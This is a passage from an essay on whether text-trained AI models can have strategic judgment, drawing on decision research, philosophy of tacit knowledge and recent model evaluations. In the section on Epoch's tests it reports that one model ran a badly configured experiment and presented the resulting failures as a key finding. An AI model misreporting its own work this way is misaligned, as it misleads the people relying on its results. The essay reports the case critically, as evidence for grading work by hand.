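# Can text-trained models acquire judgment in adversarial, changing domains?

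## The question and the argument behind it

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose well under uncertainty when the result depends on how others respond. Generals, diplomats, traders and heads of government need it most in two kinds of setting. In an adversarial domain, other people gain from a person's mistakes and change their behaviour to cause or exploit them. In a non-stationary domain, the process that produces outcomes changes over time, so a pattern that held for decades can break down. War, diplomacy and financial markets are usually both. Scholars disagree about whether an AI system trained mainly on written records can have such judgment, and doubters often argue that writing leaves out part of what good strategists know.

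Suppose a prime minister learns that a neighbouring state's military satellites have stopped transmitting. The neighbour blames her government. Her intelligence services do not know who is responsible, and no earlier incident is similar enough to give a success rate for any of her options, which makes this a novel crisis. Her AI adviser, trained on more military history and diplomatic correspondence than any person could read, recommends sending a private message and waiting twelve hours. The chief of the defence staff, who has spent thirty years dealing with the neighbour's officers, thinks that waiting will make her government look guilty, but he cannot fully explain why. People who would side with him often say that he knows something no document contains. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which a person shows in what they do but cannot fully put into words.

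### How developers make and use a text-trained model

A text-trained model is a language model whose knowledge of the world comes mainly from written records, even if its developers add further training or tools. Its core is a neural network, a large stack of simple mathematical functions connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Modern networks often have close to a trillion weights (McBride, 2026, *Mean Articulation Machines*).

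In pretraining, the first stage, developers split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Gradient descent then shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or facts of history, but the network learns them to the extent that they help with prediction. *A time for monsters* (Faraj, Perez Torrents and colleagues, 2025) gives a classic illustration of the result. Such systems represent words as lists of numbers, and the list for "king", minus the list for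 "man", plus the list for "woman", is close to the list for "queen".

After pretraining, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a maths problem, a programming job or a game many times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful actions more likely. The model can therefore learn from what worked, even if nobody has written it down.

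Developers normally fix a model's weights after training, so nothing the prime minister types to her AI adviser changes the network. The model can still learn within a conversation, because each new token depends on all the text so far. A briefing at the start, for example, shapes every later answer. This learning lasts only while the text remains in the model's input. Retrieval adds to that input by searching a store of documents, such as last night's diplomatic cables, and inserting the relevant passages.

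Retrieval is usually one part of a harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Allen and McDonald (2026) built a simple harness for *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* It passed the information in a business simulation to a model and entered the model's decisions in the simulation's input fields. The forecasting agents in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* use a more elaborate harness, with standing instructions, a toolkit and a mechanism for managing time. The company FutureSearch tuned all three on difficult web-research tasks.

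So the phrase "text-trained" can refer to three rather different things:

- A pretrained-only model has learned to predict text and has had no other training.
- A task-trained model has also acted, in exercises or games or coding environments, and the results have changed its weights.
- An equipped model has had both kinds of training and also has a harness with memory and tools, so it can look up what happened after its training ended and keep notes from one day to the next.

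The leading models of 2026 are equipped models, and many of them learn from images as well as text. The phrase "it has only read about the world" therefore poorly describes any system that a government would now be likely to consult, although most of such a system's knowledge did come from reading.

### The argument in five steps

The case against the prime minister's adviser runs as follows.

1. Strategic judgment requires knowledge of a certain kind: tacit, bodily or lived.
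2. Text does not carry that knowledge.
3. A text-trained model cannot get that knowledge in any other way.
4. Therefore a text-trained model lacks strategic judgment.
5. Therefore people should not defer to a text-trained model in a novel crisis.

Deference means letting an adviser's verdict replace one's own, wholly or in part, without checking the adviser's reasons. Premises (1) to (3) together entail (4), so anyone who rejects (4) must reject at least one of them. Any one of the three premises can be false while the other two are true.

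Premise (1) fails if good strategic choices have more than one source. People may rely on know-how they cannot state, while a machine might choose equally well by another method. Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, makes this argument in *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate*, a collection of debate essays by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026). He observes that aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and that AI systems might choose well by searching through far more options than any human team could consider. The analogy shows only that this is possible. Success in strategy is harder to judge than success in flight, and historians still argue over whether particular wartime decisions were good.

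Premise (2) conflates knowledge that is missing from the training text because nobody published it with knowledge that may be missing because nobody could write it down. McBride lists examples of both, including a firm's confidential plans, a chief executive's gut feeling about a market and the unspoken social dynamics of an industry. Confidential plans are no obstacle in principle, since the firm can show them to the model. Knowledge that nobody can write down is the serious difficulty, but people may leave traces of a skill in their writing even when they cannot describe it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that command of a natural language depends partly on tacit knowledge, which models have plainly acquired, but it leaves open whether they can acquire every form of tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than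 Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a model extract decision steps from transcripts of mathematics tutoring, and those steps helped novice tutors more than the steps that expert tutors had articulated in interviews. Tutoring schoolchildren is very different from managing a war scare, but an expert's inability to state something evidently does not mean that text lacks it.

Whether premise (3) is true depends on the type of model. It holds almost by definition for a pretrained-only model, but needs separate support for a task-trained one, because trial and error can produce skills that no author has recorded. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, offers some support in the Chatterji and colleagues collection. She argues that further training needs good answers to train towards, and that a history of marketing campaigns might provide them, but it is unclear what they would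 look like for a large decision without precedent. She adds that the common reinforcement methods do not take a model far from its pretraining, because that tends to make its behaviour unstable. An equipped model can also ask the general what he has noticed, but he can tell it only what he can put into words. James Evans, a sociologist writing in the same collection, thinks that people remain better at picking up subtle cues that require physical presence.

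A prime minister who declines to follow the model must still rely on someone's judgment, even if only her own. So (5) follows from (4) only if the available humans would judge better in this situation, or would at least know better when to distrust themselves. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School insists on this comparison, writing that the alternative to an AI system is a fallible human expert, not a perfect reasoner. He cites a study from his own laboratory in which experienced dentists looking for cavities had a false-positive rate of about 31% and a false-negative rate of about 49%. Dentists see thousands of teeth, so they get much more practice than heads of government, few of whom face more than a handful of crises, each different from the last.

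### Sceptics and optimists in research on business strategy

Business strategy also involves committing resources against rivals under uncertainty, and strategy scholars have argued over these premises at length. In March 2026 the journal *Strategy Science* published a special issue on whether AI can do strategy, following a conference in Utah in August 2025.

McBride develops the sceptical view most fully there. Frequent patterns in the training text have the largest effect on a model's weights, and the software that selects each output token usually picks from the most probable candidates and drops the rare ones. On this account, the model expresses the typical view found in what people have written on a subject. McBride's best evidence is a 2023 experiment by McCoy and colleagues with a simple cipher. The models could shift each letter by 13 places, a version common on the internet, but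 failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places, although the rule is the same. McBride also argues that much strategic knowledge is tacit, existing only in practitioners' minds or in understandings built through lived experience, and that models have "no mechanism to incorporate what has never been written". This claim combines premises (2) and (3), and it applies much better to a model that has only been pretrained than to one that has been trained on tasks.

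McBride also concludes that the current architecture makes scientific breakthroughs impossible. But in 2026 AI systems went on to prove long-open problems in mathematics. Strategy may still be different, because nobody can check a war plan in advance the way anyone with the right training or software can check a proof. The obstacle would then be the shortage of feedback, and an argument from architecture alone would be too strong.

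The historical cases that sceptics use have a similar weakness. McBride imagines asking a model trained on text up to 2006 to design a new mobile phone, and expects it to propose a keyboard, a removable battery and fast 3G data, all of which the first iPhone lacked. But McBride also reports that the head of Microsoft laughed at the iPhone, that Nokia's analysts counted the missing keyboard as a weakness and that BlackBerry's leadership dismissed it. These people had long experience of the industry and judged much as the imaginary model would have. In "Why AI Cannot Do Strategy", an essay in the Chatterji and colleagues collection, Teppo Felin imagines a model trained on all scientific text up to 1633, when Galileo was defending his view that the Earth moves round the Sun. The model would call Galileo wrong because its training text would reflect most learned opinion of the day.

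Felin's better evidence is Bonelli's study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics. They moved towards start-ups that resembled past successes, and became less likely to back the unusual ventures that turned into rare major successes. The study concerns an older family of tools, so applying it to language models requires some caution. Felin's argument does not rely on tacit knowledge. He objects that models learn from the past and from whole populations, while strategy concerns one actor's theory of the future. This is a separate argument for step (4) that does not depend on premise (2).

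Csaszar's answer is "yes", provided that scholars make strategy verifiable enough for a machine to learn from its results. He expects systems in which one model proposes a plan, another attacks it and a third simulates the competitors, rather than a chief executive asking a chatbot for the next move. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, then ran a test with verifiable outcomes. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training ended. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. Together, 346 managers recruited online made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked the full list on camera without digital help.

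The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the sums the projects went on to raise, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. The best investor reached 0.45, the worst 0.04 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. The model ordered about 79% of pairs correctly and the best investor 67%. With only 30 projects, the gap between the model and the best investor falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.063), though the gap between the model and the managers is clear. The study only partly tests the tacit-knowledge argument, because everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. An investor who is skilled at sizing up founders face to face had no chance to use that skill. The result therefore shows that models can judge well from text, but not how much the text omitted. The projects also did not change their behaviour to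 fool the forecasters.

Allen and McDonald tested choices that build on one another. In their simulation, a player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of initial revenue, and an emerging one. They ran 34 models and compared their scores with the past scores of 249 MBA students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the student average. More advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, fell below it because they earned high profits from the established technology but invested too little in the emerging one. Those models are no longer the strongest, and their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The reversal still matters because being better at mathematics, science and coding did not make the later models better strategists in this exercise.

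The editors' introduction to the issue, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), separates what a model can do from how much discretion an organisation should give it. The editors rank strategic tasks by the reasoning they require, from extrapolating a trend to building a new causal model of a situation that does not yet exist. They rank discretion separately, from an analyst's to a chief executive's. They argue that how much a model should get depends on four conditions: frequent feedback that someone can score, limited or reversible losses, an objective that people can state, and a person or body that answers for the outcome. Algorithmic trading had an accepted measure of performance early, and firms quickly handed decisions to machines.

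The prime minister's crisis meets hardly any of these conditions. It will have one outcome, the losses may be permanent, and her ministers may not agree on what success would be. She could therefore reject step (4), believing that her adviser has excellent judgment, and still accept step (5) because nobody has been able to confirm that judgment. Nobody has scored the general's record in such crises either, so the general's judgment is also unconfirmed.

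## What strategic judgment is, and when humans have it

The prime minister's decision draws on several abilities that people often treat as one. A historian who can recite every treaty between the two countries has knowledge, but may still choose badly. A staff officer who works out how many days the fuel will last is calculating. An analyst who puts the chance that the neighbour will mobilise by morning at 20% is making a prediction. Even if all three were in the room and correct, the prime minister would still have to settle what she most wants to protect, think of possible actions, work out how the neighbour would interpret each one, and decide when she has learned enough to act. Strategic judgment is the ability to do these things well, given what she could have known at the time. The outcome alone doesn't show whether she did, because it also depends on luck.

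The most famous account of this ability comes from Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. *On War* defines strategy as "the employment of the battle to gain the end of the War", so a strategist must connect each battle to the purpose of the war. Commanders must do this while new reports keep upsetting their decisions. Clausewitz writes that they need an intellect that keeps some traces of "inner light" in the obscurity, which he calls *coup d'oeil* (French for a glance), and the resolution to follow that light when it is faint. He doubted that reading could supply much of this. In a passage on battle, which the website *the art of combination* reproduces, he says that much of what a general needs must come "through some other medium than printer's type", if anyone can teach it at all. Premise (2) is nearly two centuries old. But Clausewitz was describing what successful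 commanders seem to have, and he had no way to check how often commanders who felt the same inner light were wrong.

### Is judgment separate from prediction?

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives a newer reason to think that human commanders will stay important. An earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), opens with Clausewitz's remark that "talent and genius operate outside the rules". Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Georgia Tech's summary of the paper defines judgment as determining the best way to act in line with goals and values. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this increases the demand for good data and clear judgment, as cheap printers increase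 the demand for ink. War may lack both, so they expect armies that rely on AI to run into uncertainty, friction and controversy, and to need their people more.

Decision theory has a formula that splits a choice in much the same way. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if one takes option a, and u(o) measures how good or bad that outcome would be. Prediction supplies p and judgment supplies u. Suppose the prime minister's analysts agree that a private message and a twelve-hour wait carry a 4% risk of war and a 30% risk of humiliation, while a public denial with troops on alert carries a 7% risk of war and a 5% risk of humiliation. Waiting adds 25 points of humiliation risk and removes 3 points of war risk, so it is the better choice only if war is more than about eight times as bad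 as humiliation. That ratio looks like something only she can supply.

But humiliation matters to her largely because of what might follow. A government that looks guilty or weak may lose allies or face a bolder demand next year, and she has to predict how large that danger is. Her figure for humiliation changes once she includes it, and much of what looked like a value was a forecast of later events.

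In an adversarial domain, her aims also affect the probabilities, because the neighbour's response to troops on alert depends on what it thinks she wants. The formula ranks only the options that somebody has already thought of. Offering the neighbour a joint investigation of the satellite failure might be better than both of her options, but coming up with that idea is a separate task from predicting outcomes and valuing them.

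So Goldfarb and Lindsay are right about a fairly small part of strategic judgment. Deciding how many soldiers' lives an island is worth takes a value judgment rather than a forecast, and the prime minister's decision counts because she answers to voters for it, whether or not she reasons better than a machine. But people mostly admire strategists for two other skills, seeing how others will react and finding moves nobody had listed. As prediction gets better and easier to obtain, it could replace those skills as easily as make them more valuable.

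The economic argument also dates from a time when prediction usually meant fitting a statistical model to many similar cases. Goldfarb and two fellow economists laid the groundwork for it in their book *Prediction Machines*. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, they thought AI worked best where data are rich and people can be confident in the predictions. A text-trained model will offer options, forecasts and a recommendation even on a problem with no data set. Whether those are any good is a factual question that can't be settled by defining judgment as the human part of a decision.

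### How a fire commander decides

Research on firefighters has described Clausewitz's glance more exactly. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts how the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began studying in the 1980s how commanders of fire companies choose well with no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and weigh them.

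Klein calls the process recognition-primed decision-making. Suppose a commander arrives at a burning house and recognizes a familiar kind of fire. An action that has suited such fires, such as taking a hose in through the back door, comes to mind automatically. The commander then deliberately tests the action by imagining the crew going in and considering whether the kitchen floor will hold and the hose will reach the stairs. If the commander foresees no problem, they give the order. If they do foresee one, they adjust the plan or, if no easy adjustment will work, test the next most plausible action in the same way.

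The options come from patterns that commanders have stored over more than ten years of fighting fires, talking about them and imagining them. Chess masters also draw on stored patterns. Herbert Simon and a colleague estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 of them, and Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". This explains both how *coup d'oeil* works and how it can go wrong, because a situation may only look familiar.

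Researchers have since found the same process among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations. But their field took shape partly in response to a disaster in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, studied errors of judgment, work that later won him a Nobel Prize. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but his certainty did not fade. When he and Klein began to work together, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed, because they had been studying people in different environments.

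They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. First, the environment must offer regular cues, meaning signs that are reliably related to what will happen next or what an action will achieve. A building close to collapse probably gives such signs. A share price gives hardly any, because traders would already have acted on them. Second, the person must have had enough practice to learn the cues, with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but emerges only under such conditions.

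The person's confidence is not one of the conditions. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence that repeats itself is very consistent.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is plentiful and accurate, so that practice improves judgment, and wicked if feedback misleads, so that practice can make judgment worse. His example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Strategists can be misled in the same way. A defence minister who suspects a neighbour of planning an attack may move troops to the border, and the neighbour may respond by moving its own, which the minister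 will then take as proof that the suspicion was right.

### Fires, chess, politics and nuclear crises

Chess meets both conditions almost perfectly. The rules stay the same, every game ends in a clear result, and a master has played for thousands of hours. Firefighting meets them fairly well, but only for the kinds of fire that a commander has fought. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. Ordinary fires had given them no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

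Experts do much worse at long-range political prediction, and the best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or no change, and Tetlock scored these against what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did roughly as well as someone who gave every outcome the same chance, worse than simple rules that projected recent trends, and no better than attentive newspaper readers.

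Politics offers forecasters some cues, though they are weak, and weaker the further ahead one looks. Kahneman and Klein go a little too far when they conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask how anyone could know what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. But if nothing in politics were predictable, the trend-following rules could not have beaten random guessing. Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who fitted everything into one big theory, and later tournaments over shorter periods identified "superforecasters" who were reliably better than most.

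War is harder to classify. Kahneman and Klein group it with poker, as an uncertain activity in which the best moves still raise the odds of success. That fits a junior officer who has drilled the same ambush fifty times, but a head of government in a nuclear crisis has had no such practice. Nuclear-armed states have come close to war with one another only a handful of times, most leaders never face such a crisis, and the lessons of past crises are unclear. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, but that alone doesn't show whether the leaders judged well or were lucky. Leaders also learn little from a threat that seems to have worked, since the opponent may never have meant to attack. Perhaps nuclear crises do contain regular cues, but nobody has had enough practice to learn them, and some of the feedback is probably wicked.

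If strategic judgment in a nuclear crisis requires intuition trained by experience of such crises, no living person has it. Many strategists in less extreme settings don't meet the conditions either. A review by the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Anyone who uses premise (1) to argue against the prime minister's AI adviser must therefore also apply it to the chief of the defence staff.

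The general would not necessarily fail at everything. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and that neither they nor onlookers can easily tell where the skill stops. The general has watched the neighbour's officers through thirty years of routine incidents and usually found out quickly what they did next, so he may well be good at telling whether a message from them is ordinary or alarming. But he has never seen how they react when their satellites go silent. Klein stresses that real experts can notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, so the general's unease could be a valuable warning even if his advice about what to do is no better than anyone else's.

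Machines do not necessarily judge well where human experts judge poorly. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Rules have the advantage when cues are weak because they weigh the cues the same way every time. But building such a rule requires a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that are unlikely to change, and a novel crisis offers none of these. A language model is also not a fixed rule, and may give different answers to the same question.

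### Why judgment is hard to measure

Track records are a poor way to identify good strategists because heads of government face too few comparable crises. Suppose a good strategist makes the right call 70% of the time and a poor one 50%. After three crises, the good strategist has a 34% chance of a perfect record, and the poor one still has a 12.5% chance. An observer would need to see nearly forty decisions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and no head of government faces that many comparable crises. Luck can also make unskilled people look skilled. If a hundred commanders each fight five battles with a 50% chance of winning each one, about three will win all five and be honored for it. They may well believe in their own skill, a mistake Kahneman and Klein think is common in finance.

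Even this assumes that someone can score each decision, which is hard because nobody sees what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. People who know how a crisis ended also tend to overestimate how foreseeable the ending was, so they judge a leader's gamble by whether it paid off.

Researchers who study firefighters often rely on reputation instead. They count someone as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would have spread less with that person in charge. This works fairly well among people who have seen one another handle many similar fires. But a strategist's colleagues mostly see arguments, in memos and meetings, and a good argument is much easier to recognise than good judgment.

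Language models worsen this problem because they make coherent, confident reasons very easy to produce. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals with varying experience of data science use the same AI agent on a test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less. The study was small, and somebody could later mark the answers as valid or invalid, whereas a prime minister has to decide before anyone can judge the decision.

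### Model judgment in ordinary research work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. To try to look past plausible output, people graded the work by hand against the requirements that an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models in general did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks that called for judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but still crammed so much into a chart that it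 communicated poorly, while an Epoch designer with the same task drew a simple one.

One mistake from that round shows why hand-grading matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who did not check the set-up could easily have believed the finding.

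*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new comparison of six models in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

A model can therefore top a ranking and still fall short of what an employer needs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity, but the model was one of the six that missed Epoch's standard. The faults Epoch described in October are directly relevant to the prime minister's problem, because an adviser in a crisis also has to decide what matters most and notice when a surprising result comes from its own mistake.

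How much Epoch's results count against the adviser depends on the human alternative. Epoch compared the models with the standard it sets for employees who do research regularly and can learn from one another's corrections. Those conditions are close to the practice Kahneman and Klein require. No head of government has had comparable practice at nuclear crises, so a model could be much worse than Epoch's employees at research and still judge a crisis as well as the people handling it. Epoch's tasks also had no opponent trying to mislead the model, whereas a crisis might.

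## Tacit knowledge: what experts know but cannot write down

The chief of the defence staff cannot fully explain his objection to waiting, and most skilled people cannot fully explain their judgments either. Premise (2) is the stronger claim that what he cannot say is also missing from everything anyone has written. The philosophers whom sceptics usually cite gave good reasons to believe that experts know more than they can say, but whether text lacks that knowledge is a separate question.

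### Why rules run out

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. His regress argument, best known from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), starts from the fact that people can pick the wrong rule or apply the right one at the wrong moment. If using a rule well always required another rule about how to use it, that rule would require yet another, and nobody would ever act.

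Suppose a prime minister's crisis manual has a rule against pressing a frightened opponent. To follow it, she has to recognise when an opponent is frightened. The manual could include a list of signs, such as officers who stop answering their telephones, but officers may also stop answering because they are preparing an attack. A rule for telling the two apart would also need interpreting, so at some point she has to recognise what kind of situation she is in without relying on another rule.

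Ryle's regress shows that written rules are never enough by themselves, for a person or a machine. People learn to apply rules well through practice and correction. The regress doesn't show how anyone acquires this skill, so it leaves open whether a network could learn it from a very large number of examples.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, opened his 1966 account of tacit knowledge with an example from perception, which *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts. People can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how, and so "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi thought that we rely on details such as the nose and the hairline while attending to the whole face. Focusing on the details can spoil a performance, as when pianists think about their fingers and falter.

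But Polanyi's example also included the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness could assemble a likeness. A witness who could not describe a face could still tell whether each drawing matched it. The police could therefore record on paper what the witness knew but could not put into words, because they had found a better method than asking for a description.

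Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, used similar ideas to argue in 1972 that AI programs built from explicit rules would fail, because skill depends on know-how that rules cannot capture. He and his brother Stuart later described how learners stop relying on rules as they gain skill. A new driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert, after thousands of drives, can tell when to change without thinking of any rule. The brothers also had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him. He still matched a slightly weaker master, so he can hardly have been choosing his moves by deliberate calculation.

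This fits what Klein found among fire commanders. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into if–then rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) recounts that these "expert systems" succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. Language models, by contrast, learn from examples. Dreyfus also believed that skill needs a body, which is a separate argument.

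### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thinks that the word "tacit" covers three different things, with different obstacles to writing them down.

- Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so, perhaps because it is secret or because those who have it don't realise that others lack it. A storekeeper who can find every spare part without a list has knowledge of this kind.
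- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing the physics, and the physics would not help them, because nobody can do the sums fast enough to steer by them.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Cycling through traffic takes a sense of when drivers will give way and what a glance from one of them means. This differs between Amsterdam and Delhi and changes over the years.

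As Chuma and colleagues summarise his view, people can make relational knowledge explicit and machines can reproduce somatic knowledge, but nobody will make collective knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future.

Collins's best-known study shows how much good technical writing can leave out. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. The design was in print, but no team got a laser to work from published articles alone. Every team that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges, and contact with a go-between who had not built one was not enough.

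For the laser to work, one of its electrical leads had to be short. At first, even people with working lasers did not know this, so they could not have reported it. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without knowing that it mattered.

The study is good evidence against relying on published articles. But the length of the lead was relational knowledge, and anyone who noticed that it mattered could pass it on in one line of text. A text-trained model that had read only the articles would probably have failed as the British teams did. It might have done better with photographs of a working laser and transcripts of the telephone calls.

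The general's knowledge of the neighbour probably includes all three kinds. He may remember what a deputy commander told him over dinner, which he could repeat to the prime minister or her AI adviser. He may feel tension in a room before he can say what caused it. And he may sense how blunt a note can be before the neighbour's officers take it as a threat, which is closest to what Collins means by collective knowledge.

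### What text records without stating it

English speakers say "a small green bag", not "a green small bag". Most of them could not state the rule, but they follow it when they write, so a model that learns to predict English text learns it too. Text therefore includes both descriptions of skills and the results of using them, such as chess games, court judgments, repair logs and transcripts of negotiations.

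How much of a skill a model can recover from such results depends on what people happened to write down. The text has to show what the skilled person did and what they were responding to, in enough cases for the pattern to stand out from accidents. It also helps if something marks which actions worked, since otherwise the model learns from poor performances as well as good ones.

The score of a chess game gives every position, every move and the result, and millions of games are available. An official note of the general's last meeting may give his reply but leave out the long pause that prompted it. If nobody recorded the pause, training on the note cannot recover it. Governments also keep many such notes secret. Premise (2) is therefore close to true for some skills and plainly false for others, and an expert's inability to explain a skill is a poor guide to which group it belongs in.

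### Can a network have tacit knowledge?

A sceptic could reply that copying expert behaviour doesn't give a model knowledge. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for whether a system has knowledge. A database that stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge of that fact. Another system may give answers that fit a rule although nothing inside it corresponds to the rule. Davies used "tacit knowledge" for the case between these, in which the system doesn't store the rule as a statement but a structure inside it carries out what the rule describes.

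*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains its three conditions using an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin.

1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. Causal systematicity: a single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that depend on the same fact. A network that had memorised every sentence separately would fail.
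3. Syntactic structure: those inputs must share a property that makes the network process them through that mechanism.

Davies denied that networks of this type could meet the third condition. In such a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no identical part that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that the part need not be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and that similarity may be enough to trigger the same mechanism.

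Meng and colleagues found components in GPT-J, an early language model, that seemed to store particular facts. They edited these components, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually changed the model's answers to paraphrased questions as well and left most unrelated facts alone, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised each sentence separately.

Budding calls this preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reliably show where a model stores a fact.

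Budding's argument is plausible, but it shows less about strategy than the word "tacit" suggests. The general's knowledge is tacit because he cannot state it. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, and the network's knowledge of this is tacit in Davies's sense because of how the network stores it. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a network's weights hold only a list of memorised sentences, but it doesn't show that they hold anything like a feel for the neighbour's officers.

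### Reading about a society and living in it

Collins's own objection to language machines concerns collective knowledge. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argues that a computer will not fully master human language until it is embedded in human society, because conventions keep changing and people learn the new ones by taking part in society.

He illustrates the danger of relying on reading with a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have found a link between gamma-ray bursts and signals from his gravitational-wave detectors. The paper looked like any other in physics, but specialists ignored it because they had stopped believing Weber's results years before. Someone who had only read the journals could not have known this. Diplomacy has the same problem, since a foreign ministry issues many protests and its counterparts learn which ones to take seriously.

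But another of Collins's findings supports the opposite view. He spent decades talking with gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine specialists tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven could not decide and two chose Collins. He concluded that people can become fluent in a field through conversation alone.

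A language model is trained on far more conversation than Collins ever heard, although none of that conversation was addressed to the model or corrected its mistakes. Training on people's judgments supplies some correction, but conventions keep changing after training ends, and the model then depends on retrieval to keep up. Collins's objection therefore applies most strongly to a model that nobody has updated or corrected, and is weaker as a claim that writing cannot carry social knowledge at all.

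### Skill as a continuous adjustment

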